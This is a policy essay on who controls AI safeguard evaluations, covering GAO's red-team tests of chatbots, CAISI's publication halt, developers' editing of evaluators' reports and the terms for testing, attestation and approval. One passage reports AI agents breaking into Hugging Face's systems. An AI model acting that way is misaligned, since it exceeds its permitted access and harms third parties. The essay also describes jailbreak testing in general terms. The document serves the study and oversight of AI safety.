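CAISI's reports on Chinese models also show that it can write such disclosures. It may have been freer to publish them because anyone can download those models, so it could test them without the developers' cooperation. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared about a month after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations, so any ban had exceptions.

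### What GAO's readers still cannot check

Readers can judge the limits of GAO's finding more easily than they can check whether it is true, because they have to trust GAO that the platforms supplied the important parts of the plans. GAO could have reduced this problem by dividing each plan into elements and publishing how many came from the platform, outside sources and the investigators. Publishing that nine of 14 elements came from the platform (an invented example) would address much of OpenAI's objection without disclosing what the plan contained.

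The investigators' skill is also hard to judge. They posed as people who knew little about AI, but they may have known a great deal about jailbreaks, explosives or power grids. GAO calls its bypass techniques "common", and the short times support this, but a technique can be common among specialists and unknown to everyone else. A sentence on each investigator's relevant experience would help.

Readers also can't tell how far other experts would agree that the plans were viable. GAO may have relied on a single specialist for some judgements, and that specialist may have known what the investigators suspected. GAO could have asked two more experts to separately rate the same material, mixed with plans it knew were unworkable, and published how often the three agreed.

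After the tests ended, one company suspended an investigator's account and two others removed parts of the chat histories. GAO could not tell whether the removals were safeguards or errors, though the companies could probably find out from their own records. A safeguard that acted this late could not take back the answers, but it might have led staff to report a real attacker to the police.

If GAO shared its transcripts with the developers in confidence, they could check more of this than the public can. Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the findings. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the company asked for more detail to reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards.

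OpenAI had an incentive to dispute GAO's account, but when it reviewed ChatGPT's responses, it found three that fell short of its policies. This gives some independent support to GAO's finding about ChatGPT, though it does not show that those three responses were enough to plan an attack.

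## Who controls the evaluator and the publication of its findings

GAO could publish an unfavourable report on four companies because it tested their products without asking their permission, took no money from them and was only required to hear their objections. Few testers have that freedom. Even when a tester chooses good requests, employs skilled attackers and scores the answers fairly, someone else may decide whether the test takes place and what the public learns from it.

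Whoever controls access to the models can deny the tester access to the next one, or grant it too late for a thorough test. Whoever funds and directs the tester can choose what it tests, replace its head or leave it short of staff. Anyone with the right to edit or block a report can weaken a damaging sentence, or delay the report until the product is out of date. Whoever chooses which results to publish can mislead the public by leaving some out, even if the rest appear unaltered.

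Some political influence on an evaluator is harmless. The American Evaluation Association (2021), a professional body, defines an independent government evaluator as one that controls its "evaluation questions, design, methods, and findings". The association accepts that politicians may suggest topics. By this standard, a minister may ask for a test of a particular chatbot but may not rewrite the result.

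### How true results can mislead

Suppose a government body tests 20 products, and the safeguards hold in ten tests and fail in the other ten. Its superiors let it publish nine of the good results and one of the bad. Every report is accurate, but someone who reads all ten will conclude that safeguards hold 90% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. In general,

share of good results among published ones = s × a ÷ (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

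where s is the share of all tests with a good result, a is the share of good results that the body publishes, and b is the share of bad results that it publishes. If a and b are equal, the answer is simply s. So a body that publishes only two reports in ten, chosen by lottery, gives a fair but imprecise picture, while one that publishes most of its reports and holds back only the worst gives a flattering one.

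Readers are harder to mislead if they know which tests took place. With a list of all 20 products, they would see that ten reports are missing and that between 9 and 19 of the tests went well. That range is wide, but it would keep them from assuming that the 90% applies to all 20 products.

Selective publication can also mislead readers about a single product. If five teams each spend a day attacking its safeguard, and each independently has a 60% chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one team fails is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The developer can then report only a failed attempt and truthfully say that experts attacked the safeguard for a day without breaking it.

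CAISI's most detailed public safeguard results concern Chinese models, while its findings on American models reach the public mostly through the developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and those Anthropic published with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Transformer suggests that UK AISI is better at this work, which may be true. But CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and it may also have found flaws in the later models that nobody published. Outsiders cannot tell whether a tester found nothing or its findings were kept private.

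### The halt in CAISI's public reports

In June 2026, about a week after President Trump signed the executive order on testing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the President on cybersecurity. CAISI continued to test models and share its results inside the government. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reprints the Journal's account, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

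The sources linked the halt to national security and to a dispute over who should run the tests. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted evaluations to give more weight to security. Other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In her reply, a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor explained the halt. She said that many agencies contribute to the President's AI policy and that "the entire administration is working closely together".

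A temporary halt could plausibly be justified, because a civilian agency that published its own results alongside the order's classified assessment might have disclosed something the classified work was meant to protect. But the White House finished the framework for the new tests by early August, and in November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

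The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July was an exception to the halt. It rated the Chinese model well below its American rivals, a result the administration had good reason to welcome. We would expect such an exception if officials were choosing reports by their results, but one case is weak evidence. They may instead have allowed the report because a foreign government co-wrote it, or because anyone can download the model and test it.

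Halting publication entirely would at least prevent the government from choosing which findings to release. But the developers also know what CAISI found and can still announce it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic could have left out the testers' findings if they had been less favorable.

A legal duty to publish would help, though the Pentagon's experience suggests it may not be enough. The law requires the Pentagon's office for testing new weapons to post its annual reports to Congress online. According to Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the office has taken down all of its public reports and now shows them only to people with a Defense Department access card. An official said the reason was that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The department had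 earlier cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%.

The official's worry is reasonable for unrepaired weapons flaws, but it is a weaker reason to withdraw every report, including old ones. The legal duty gave Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross a strong basis for their letter demanding an explanation. Some members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI stopped publishing, but they can cite only its past practice because it has no similar duty.

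### The testing framework that nobody outside can read

The June order also called for a framework for the voluntary tests. The White House completed it but did not publish it, so outsiders don't know what standards the government asks companies to meet or whether the tests cover safeguards. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or even say whether they took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that his company had submitted its Astra model for review, and called the process "productive". Outsiders can't tell from his comment whether the government found nothing wrong or found serious faults that OpenAI then repaired.

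Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts that the government should withhold anything that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but he sees no such reason to hide the definition of a "covered model" or the criteria for judging one. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is generally wary of regulation, and he objects to the secrecy rather than to lenient testing. He argues that while the criteria stay secret, people will suspect favouritism when the government lets a model through and a grudge when it blocks one, as it did with Fable 5. Published criteria would let others check whether either suspicion is justified.

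Customers abroad have a related worry. On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its restrictions on access to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They warned that companies and governments might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could cut off American ones without notice, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They asked for an unclassified explanation within 30 days, with a classified annex if needed, and for a framework set by law. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked in October how far the industry had influenced the White House framework. Such letters put pressure on officials but cannot force them to answer.

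A lawsuit can force at least a response. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out and learned little more than the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told him that secret rules invite corruption, as well as mistakes that openness could prevent. She expected to agree soon on a timetable for further documents.

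The two sides reached an agreement that month. But on 2 November The Information reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, had written to Protect Democracy declining to produce key documents. If the agreement was the timetable that El-Mallawany expected, it committed the government to dates, but officials could still claim that the law exempts particular records. A court can then decide whether the exemptions apply.

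### CAISI's leaders, its money and the White House

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Some officials attributed the decision to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Burns's successor resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

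The same article reports that the White House recently became more closely involved. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The article quotes neither official as saying that this has happened, so it is evidence only that the White House has an opportunity to interfere. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

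Others argue that closeness to the President could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money, and it needs both. It gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer estimates that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The two estimates may refer to different years, but by either one CAISI can pay for far fewer hours of expert attacks on safeguards. CAISI also seems to have had little influence on the June ban. According to Transformer, it appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the ban, but the President's advisers and several business leaders had much more effect on the decision.

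UK AISI is close to its head of government too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute still publishes findings that embarrass developers, so closeness alone doesn't silence a tester. But Leung's second job lets the institute influence the prime minister, whereas a reporting line to the White House lets the White House influence CAISI. Because the American arrangement is informal, there may be no document specifying who can change a finding.

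Prominence may also bring more secrecy. Trump has put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that, with such appointments, the administration treats model safety as a security matter that calls for executive discretion and gives less weight to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. If he is right, a better-funded CAISI might run better tests and publish less about them.

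OpenAI, a company CAISI tests, has also asked the government to strengthen CAISI. Its lobbying for CAISI's budget is welcome if it leads to better tests, but a tester that relies on such support has a reason to avoid annoying the company, even if the money comes from Congress.

### UK AISI's loss of early access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first, which had not happened with an earlier Anthropic model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, explained this in a letter to a parliamentary committee chairman. He wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

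Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources said the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request, saying that the companies are American and that the government treats every new frontier model this way. When ITPro published its article, neither company had replied to its request for confirmation.

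The official's account fits the June order, under which developers are asked to give the government access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. It is harder to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Perhaps the US tests of Astra ended early enough to leave time for UK AISI's. If so, the policy only makes UK AISI test after the US government. That may still prevent UK AISI from testing a model at all before release, because a developer that wants to release the model as soon as the US tests end has no reason to wait for another government.

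Once a model is public, the institute can attack it like anyone else, but by then attackers can already exploit any weakness it finds. Developers also have less reason to hand over unprotected versions and internal documents after the launch. Outsiders lose a second opinion on American models from a government that doesn't answer to the White House. UK AISI responded diplomatically in public, stressing its close work with the US government and both companies and saying of the risks of advanced AI that "no country can tackle them alone".

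According to these reports, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked developers to delay foreign tests and refused to release key documents about the domestic ones, while its head helped stop CAISI's publications. Each step may have had a good security reason, but together the steps leave outsiders with fewer ways to find out whether the office, or a tester it oversees, has made a mistake.

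The European Commission has stronger legal rights. The EU's AI Act lets it obtain access to general-purpose models through their ordinary programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, welcomed draft rules specifying that this includes access to the model's weights and the machines it runs on, and every level of access that the developer gives its own staff. A developer could not withdraw this legal right after an unwelcome report, though the Commission would still need skilled testers to use it.

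### What developers may remove from evaluators' reports

Private evaluators must negotiate for access, and the developers they test help decide what they may publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. As of 5 October, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over what these evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* adds that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

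The companies fear that evaluators who have worked inside one laboratory could carry its secrets to a rival. The fear is legitimate, and technology companies routinely forbid contractors to share confidential information. The negotiators have discussed letting the company's staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from serving two laboratories at once. But the information a company most wants to protect can be what a reader needs to judge a risk. For example, the way a classifier decides what to block is a trade secret and may also be the classifier's main weakness.

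Anthropic told Reuters it was inaccurate to say it sought control over publication in all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, the company reserves the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it does not seek approval rights over full texts. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major cuts.

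OpenAI's rule is better than an undisclosed veto because readers at least learn that something is missing. They would learn more if the evaluator could also state what kind of information the company had removed and whether it affected the conclusions. Anthropic's approval right gives it the most control over new evaluators, whose work readers know least. A contract that Reuters saw bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so the scope of the company's veto depends on what counts as confidential.

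A report on a July 2026 incident shows these pressures in practice. Two research non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated after agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed.

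The evaluators also disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected how they wrote and edited the report. This shows that a developer can influence a report without using any right to edit it, because the evaluators know they will need its permission next time. Outsiders cannot measure how much the wording changed. Publishing the draft alongside the final report, with only the confidential passages blacked out, would let readers judge.

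Company staff can help evaluators notice gaps, if they feel free to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. If so, evaluators who depend on the company's documents would find it harder to learn what those documents omit.

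Outsiders also can't rely on checks within the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers and gave seven of them zero for the role of internal audit. The scores reflect companies' written commitments, so some companies may have auditors their policies don't mention.

In September, evaluators published a letter setting out minimum conditions for their work, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The conditions include independent control of findings, broad access to AI laboratories and protection from retaliation. AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September that includes a pledge to work with an independent evaluator but does not explain how the evaluator should work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an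 AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and companies as lopsided, because each evaluator has to negotiate with the company it assesses without common rules.

How to fund evaluators is also unsettled. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a shared fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund by bringing in its founding members. This would make it harder for one company to punish a critic, but an evaluator whose findings annoyed the whole industry could still lose funding unless someone outside the industry decided who got the money.

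### Independence rules and assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues have proposed detailed rules for auditors of AI companies. Auditors would have to be free from commercial and political influence and disclose their financial ties. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between the industry and auditing, in either direction, would have to wait before starting. According to the paper, developers currently usually grant deep access under individual contracts that the public seldom sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

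CAISI tests Anthropic's models, and its director, who served only briefly, was a former Anthropic researcher. Under the proposal, his appointment would be questionable unless he had completed the waiting period. Dismissing him because the administration was quarrelling with Anthropic, if that was the reason, would breach the rule against political influence. A published waiting-period rule, applied before his appointment, could have dealt with the conflict of interest without political interference.

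Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader review of its risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

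On this scale, the 2025 tests by CAISI and UK AISI probably rank no higher than AAL-1. The testers had good access, but they examined only particular systems and mostly had to trust the material that the developers supplied. The levels measure only how much an auditor can find out about a company, so a government laboratory could reach AAL-4 and still be forbidden to publish any of its findings.

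The table compares the main testers with conditions drawn from the paper, the evaluators' letter and the American Evaluation Association's definition.

| Condition | CAISI | UK AISI | GAO | Private evaluators inside AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access without the developer's consent | No | No, and US officials have reportedly asked developers to delay it | Yes, to public products only | No |
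| Funding that does not come from developers | Yes, but little | Yes | Yes | Unsettled |
| Control of methods and conclusions | Unclear since the informal reporting to the White House began | Yes, as far as outsiders can tell | Yes | Anthropic promises it to evaluators it already knows; OpenAI has promised editorial independence |
| Control of publication | No, according to reports of the June halt | In part; it often leaves findings about named products to the developer | Yes, after hearing the companies | Depends on the contract |

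GAO does best in the table, but its independence comes partly from doing without the deep access that makes a test of safeguards most informative. CAISI and UK AISI get that access by staying on good terms with developers. A body with both independence and deep access would need a legal right of access, like the European Commission's, and a rule that commits it, before it knows the result, to publishing it.

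*What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian government guidance from ISED, offers a starting point for such a rule. It asks evaluators to be as open as possible by default, so that readers can assess a test's quality and limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. Under that default, anyone who wanted to withhold something would have to give a reason for each omission. By contrast, under the reported halt in June, CAISI needed permission to publish anything.

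Someone also has to check that nobody interferes with the evaluators' work. For private auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. For CAISI, GAO could do part of this under its existing right to see federal records. It could compare the testers' drafts with the final versions, count the conclusions that changed and ask who requested each change. It could then publish the count without disclosing any secret finding.

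## Assessment, approval and endorsement

A government body that is free to publish its test of a safeguard still has to decide how much to claim. It can say that it tested the safeguard or report what it found, both of which are assessment. It can also say that the safeguard meets a stated requirement, which standards bodies call "attestation". Permitting a release is approval, and recommending a product is endorsement.

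Officials often make several of these statements together, but any of them can be true without the others. A government can test a safeguard and find it useless. It can also allow the release of a model with weak safeguards because it thinks the benefits outweigh the risk, and still advise its own staff not to use the model.

### What each statement needs

Engineers had a vocabulary for such statements long before chatbot testing began. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the current edition of the international standard, defines that vocabulary for all kinds of products and services. The definition of approval comes from the 2004 edition and remains in Electropedia's *approval* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of technical terms.

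| Statement | Nearest standard term | Evidence it needs | Authority it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| We tested it | Testing | A procedure, and a record of what the tester examined and when | Access to the product |
| We found this | Results of testing | The results, with enough about the method to interpret them | Freedom to publish |
| It meets a stated requirement | Attestation, or certification if the body is independent | A written requirement, results that bear on it, and a review of whether they are enough | Recognised competence and impartiality |
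| It may be released | Approval | Whatever the law demands, which may not include a test | Legal power to refuse |
| We recommend it | Endorsement, in ordinary language | A comparison with the alternatives for a particular use | The right to speak for the body about commercial products |

The standard defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of a product according to a procedure. A ten-minute test and a six-week test both qualify, so readers learn very little from the statement "we tested it". Testers may also report opinions and interpretations, so a test report can properly include an expert's remark that a safeguard is strong, next to the results the expert is interpreting.

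Attestation takes several steps. First, someone states the requirement. The tester then gathers evidence, a reviewer considers whether it is suitable and sufficient, and someone decides whether it demonstrates that the product meets the requirement. The attesting body can issue its statement only after that decision. Without a stated requirement, a tester can't attest to anything, however good the test was.

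Suppose a safeguard must take experts at least 100 hours, on average, to defeat with a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. If every hour of searching has the same chance of success, testers who search for 300 hours and find nothing can claim with about 95% confidence that the safeguard meets this requirement. They can't claim this after only 100 hours, because a safeguard that takes experts just 50 hours on average to defeat would survive a search of that length about 14% of the time. Testers could truthfully report that they found no universal jailbreak after either search, but only the longer search supports the attestation.

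Under the ISO/IEC standard, an attestation about a product is a certification if an independent body makes it and a declaration if the product's provider makes it. An outside firm's work still counts as the provider's own if the firm acts for the provider and under its control. A provider that advertises such a firm's favourable report as "independent certification" has therefore only made a declaration. Even a genuine certificate doesn't by itself give a buyer any legal guarantee.

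Electropedia defines approval as permission to market or use a product for stated purposes or under stated conditions. An authority may grant it because the product meets requirements or merely because a procedure has been completed, so approval alone doesn't show that a product passed a demanding test. In either case, the authority must have the power to refuse permission. Without that power, it can only give an opinion. CAISI has no such power over AI models.

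### How existing bodies keep the statements apart

UK AISI wrote in February 2024 that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It also does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate, and it leaves developers responsible for release decisions. AISI describes itself as a "secondary check", not a regulator. Because the field lacked established standards, AISI could report what it found but had little basis for attesting that a system met a standard.

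NIST's standard wording, in *Copyrights & Disclaimers*, is that any mention of a commercial product on its web pages is for information only and implies no recommendation. Similar language appears across the Commerce Department. *Disclaimer*, from NOAA, the department's ocean and weather agency, tells readers not to interpret the naming of a product as an "endorsement, recommendation, or preference by the Department of Commerce".

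These notices are useful, but NIST's covers only NIST's own pages, and NOAA's covers only the document that contains it. If a developer reports on its own website that NIST's researchers admire its product, neither notice appears beside the claim. Readers are most likely to mistake a finding for a recommendation when they read about it on the developer's site.

NIST's tests of face recognition software show how much a testing body can publish while keeping its test material secret. NIST runs each developer's software on images the developer hasn't seen. Patrick Grother, a NIST scientist who works on the tests, called this "the gold standard" because it leaves fewer opportunities to cheat, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

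Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, list the steps:

1. NIST checks that the software gives the same outputs on its computers as on the developer's.
2. It measures the software's speed.
3. It runs the full evaluation.
4. It writes a report.
5. It publishes the report.

The initial check addresses a problem in safeguard tests, where the tester may not know whether it has the right version. The published reports give error rates for whole sets of images, particular groups of people and particular types of image. NIST updates them whenever a new algorithm completes the test, so that readers can compare products. NIST normally lets developers submit software only once every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune it to the hidden images. It has since renamed the tests but kept the same procedures for taking part.

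None of those five steps produces a certificate. Buyers have to decide for themselves which error rate is good enough, and an airport may reasonably choose a different one from a police force. Still, many public and private contracts expect or explicitly require a NIST evaluation, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. A careless buyer could confuse "tested" with "approved", since a contract that asks only for an evaluation would admit software that did badly in it, but anyone can look up the software's results.

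Developers can't hide a bad result in NIST's face recognition tests. They may not take part anonymously, and under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) they acknowledge in advance that NIST will publish their results under their names. In March 2026 NIST was still adding newcomers to its public tables, including the American company Iris ID, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

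CAISI could not copy all of NIST's face recognition testing, because leading AI developers usually keep their models on their own machines. Face recognition developers hand over their software, and NIST keeps its test images secret by barring the software from connecting to any outside computer. But CAISI would need no new technology to agree with a developer, before a test, that it will publish the result.

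**Cryptographic modules.** NIST and Canada's cybersecurity agency run a programme that certifies cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Modules must meet a published standard, FIPS 140-3. A manufacturer has an accredited laboratory test its module, and programme staff review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate for a named version. This process includes every step of attestation, yet the certification mark still carries a notice that it implies no endorsement.

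Such certificates are possible because the standard can list what a module must do, such as use particular algorithms and check itself for faults when it starts. AI safeguards have no agreed list of this kind yet. A government body could write one, but a safeguard might meet every requirement and still fail against a jailbreak invented the following week.

**Crash tests.** The US road safety agency, NHTSA, publishes its crash test procedures and each car's rating, from one to five stars. It buys the cars from dealers, so it tests what customers drive. The stars are findings and do not give permission to sell the car. American carmakers themselves certify that their cars meet the legal safety standards, which in ISO/IEC's terms is a declaration.

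NHTSA can publish its whole procedure because a concrete barrier doesn't adapt to the car's design. If a manufacturer strengthens the front of a car to do well in the published test, the car protects people better in that kind of crash. Tuning a classifier to published requests may not improve protection in the same way, so safeguard testers have a reason for secrecy that crash testers lack. That reason doesn't justify withholding an overall result like NHTSA's star rating.

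### The words used about Fable 5

Much of the confusion over Fable 5 came from people who turned one kind of statement into another.

| Wording | Statement it makes | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong" | We tested it, with an opinion where the findings should be | A test took place, on Anthropic's word |
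| Commerce Secretary Lutnick: "analyze and approve Fable 5" | We examined it, and it may be released | The permission, but not what the analysis involved |
| Jacobs's headline: "federal approval" | It may be released | The end of the export controls |
| Poireault's subheading: "New US-Approved Safeguards" | The safeguards meet a requirement | Permission to release the model |
| ANI: the model "met the US government's requirements" | It meets a requirement | No published requirement for the safeguards |
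| Fox Business: restrictions lifted "after a review" | It may be released, after an examination | The same, though not what the review covered |

Anthropic did not claim that CAISI had approved or recommended Fable 5. Its sentence is closest to the opinions that a tester may add to test results, but Anthropic left out the results. The company had reported more in its 2025 post on joint testing, where it described weaknesses that the government teams had found and that readers could weigh.

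Lutnick announced his decision on X. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes the post, in which he wrote that his department had "worked closely with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not say who did the analysis or what they found. The wording also suggests that Anthropic helped with it, which makes the post weaker evidence of an independent assessment. Neither of the stated aims, stronger American leadership in AI and "alignment across the US Government" (presumably agreement among agencies), is a property of a safeguard.

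"Approve" is accurate only in a narrow sense. Fable 5 had never needed the department's approval for sale, and Lutnick was only lifting his own export controls. His letter of 12 June cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. His authority covered exports, so a hospital in Ohio can't use the decision to judge whether the product's safeguards suit it.

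If the letter had stated a condition, for example that Fable 5 must not produce exploit code when someone uses Amazon's method, CAISI could have tested for that and attested to the result. Officials may have set such a condition privately. The promises that Lutnick cited when he lifted the controls mostly concern Anthropic's future conduct, so they don't provide a condition to test the model against.

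ANI's *US lifts export controls on Anthropics Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* read Lutnick's post as a sign that the two sides had made sure the model met the government's requirements, although Lutnick mentioned none. Poireault described the government as approving the model's safeguards rather than the model itself. But Anthropic also wrote of the government's "approval" of Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards, so the government can evidently approve a model for reasons other than the strength of its classifiers. Poireault's inference is understandable, because the new classifier and the permission arrived together.

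Officials also spoke of approving customers. According to Gold, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small number of government-approved partners. Officials were judging who could be trusted with the model. A reader who sees "government-approved" in a headline about AI therefore has to find out whether officials approved the model, its safeguards or its users.

Jacobs's headline is defensible because the government had given permission, but many readers will take "federal approval" next to "tougher safeguards" to mean that the government had approved the safeguards. Fox Business avoided this problem by reporting that officials lifted export restrictions after a review. That wording is just as short and clear, and it implies nothing about the product's quality.

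### When a plain verdict is enough

Officials may reply that they don't have time for such distinctions. With a widely used product off the market, Lutnick's department had to decide whether to let it return. A minister in that position needs an answer of "strong enough" or "not strong enough", and a table of confidence intervals may only delay the decision. Experts' judgement is also useful when nobody publishes the data behind it. After an earthquake, people rely on an engineer who looks at a building for 20 minutes and tells them whether they can go back in. The ISO/IEC definition of inspection also lets an examiner use professional judgement to decide whether a product meets a general requirement.

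This reply is right for the person who asked for the verdict. Lutnick could ask CAISI's researchers what they meant by "extraordinarily strong", how long they had tried and what worried them most. He could also reverse his decision if they turned out to be wrong. A bank that reads the same words on Anthropic's website can't ask CAISI anything, and it can't tell whether the researchers answered the question that matters to a bank.

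A bare verdict can still inform outsiders if they know how the testers use their words. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the safeguard is strong, after the verdict = odds before × (a ÷ b)

where a is the share of strong safeguards that the testers call strong, and b is the share of weak ones that they call strong. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a safeguard is as likely to be strong as weak. If the testers praise 90% of strong safeguards and 30% of weak ones, their praise raises the odds to three to one, a probability of 75%. If they praise 90% of both, the reader learns nothing.

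Structural engineers have a long public record for estimating such rates, because some of the buildings they approve later collapse. CAISI has published few verdicts on safeguards, and its researchers reportedly praised both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5. The phrase would be more informative if readers had seen CAISI withhold it from another product.

Urgency also justifies delaying publication of the evidence, but not withholding it permanently. By 1 July Fable 5 was back on the market and the emergency was over, so CAISI no longer needed to save time by omitting the basis for its view. Even during the emergency, CAISI could have stated the limits of its verdict. To give an invented example, it could have written, "Four of our testers spent 40 hours on the version dated 28 June and could not get working exploit code from it." An official can read that in ten seconds and act on it,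 and an outsider can see which questions it leaves unanswered.

A provisional verdict works best if the body that issued it can take it back. Under ISO/IEC's terms, a body may suspend all or part of a statement for a time, or withdraw it, for example because the product no longer meets the requirement. Each statement has a scope, which specifies the products and characteristics it covers, so readers can tell what has been suspended or withdrawn. Nobody could withdraw "extraordinarily strong" in the same way, because the phrase has no stated scope. If a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 appeared, readers would not know whether it contradicted CAISI's view or fell outside what the researchers had tested.

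### When a company overstates the finding

Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic's sentence matches what CAISI's researchers told the company. But developers have a commercial reason to make a finding sound like an approval, so a testing body should decide in advance how to respond when a developer does this.

If a company overstates what an assessment means, a certifying body can withdraw its certificate, but a body that only tests has to correct the public record. If it stays silent, many people will reasonably assume that it agrees with the company. It should first ask the company to change the wording within a day or two, then publish a correction if the company refuses. The correction can be short and need not reveal any findings, for example: "We tested this product's cyber safeguards in June. We did not assess whether it was fit for release, and we do not recommend products." A body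 under orders not to publish its evaluations might still get permission to publish this correction, since it contains nothing an attacker could use.

The body can't correct every inaccurate headline, but it could keep a public page with the exact wording of each conclusion it has allowed a company to quote. A journalist who wanted to write "US-approved safeguards" could then check that phrase against the page.

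It is easier to prevent the problem in the testing agreement. The agreement could let a company quote the body's conclusions only in words the body has agreed to. It could also let the body publish the rest of a report once the company quotes any part of it, except for details that would help attackers or expose trade secrets. A company with a mixed report would then have to quote nothing or accept that the body may publish the weaknesses along with the praise. Some companies would quote nothing, so the public would learn less but would also be less likely to be misled.

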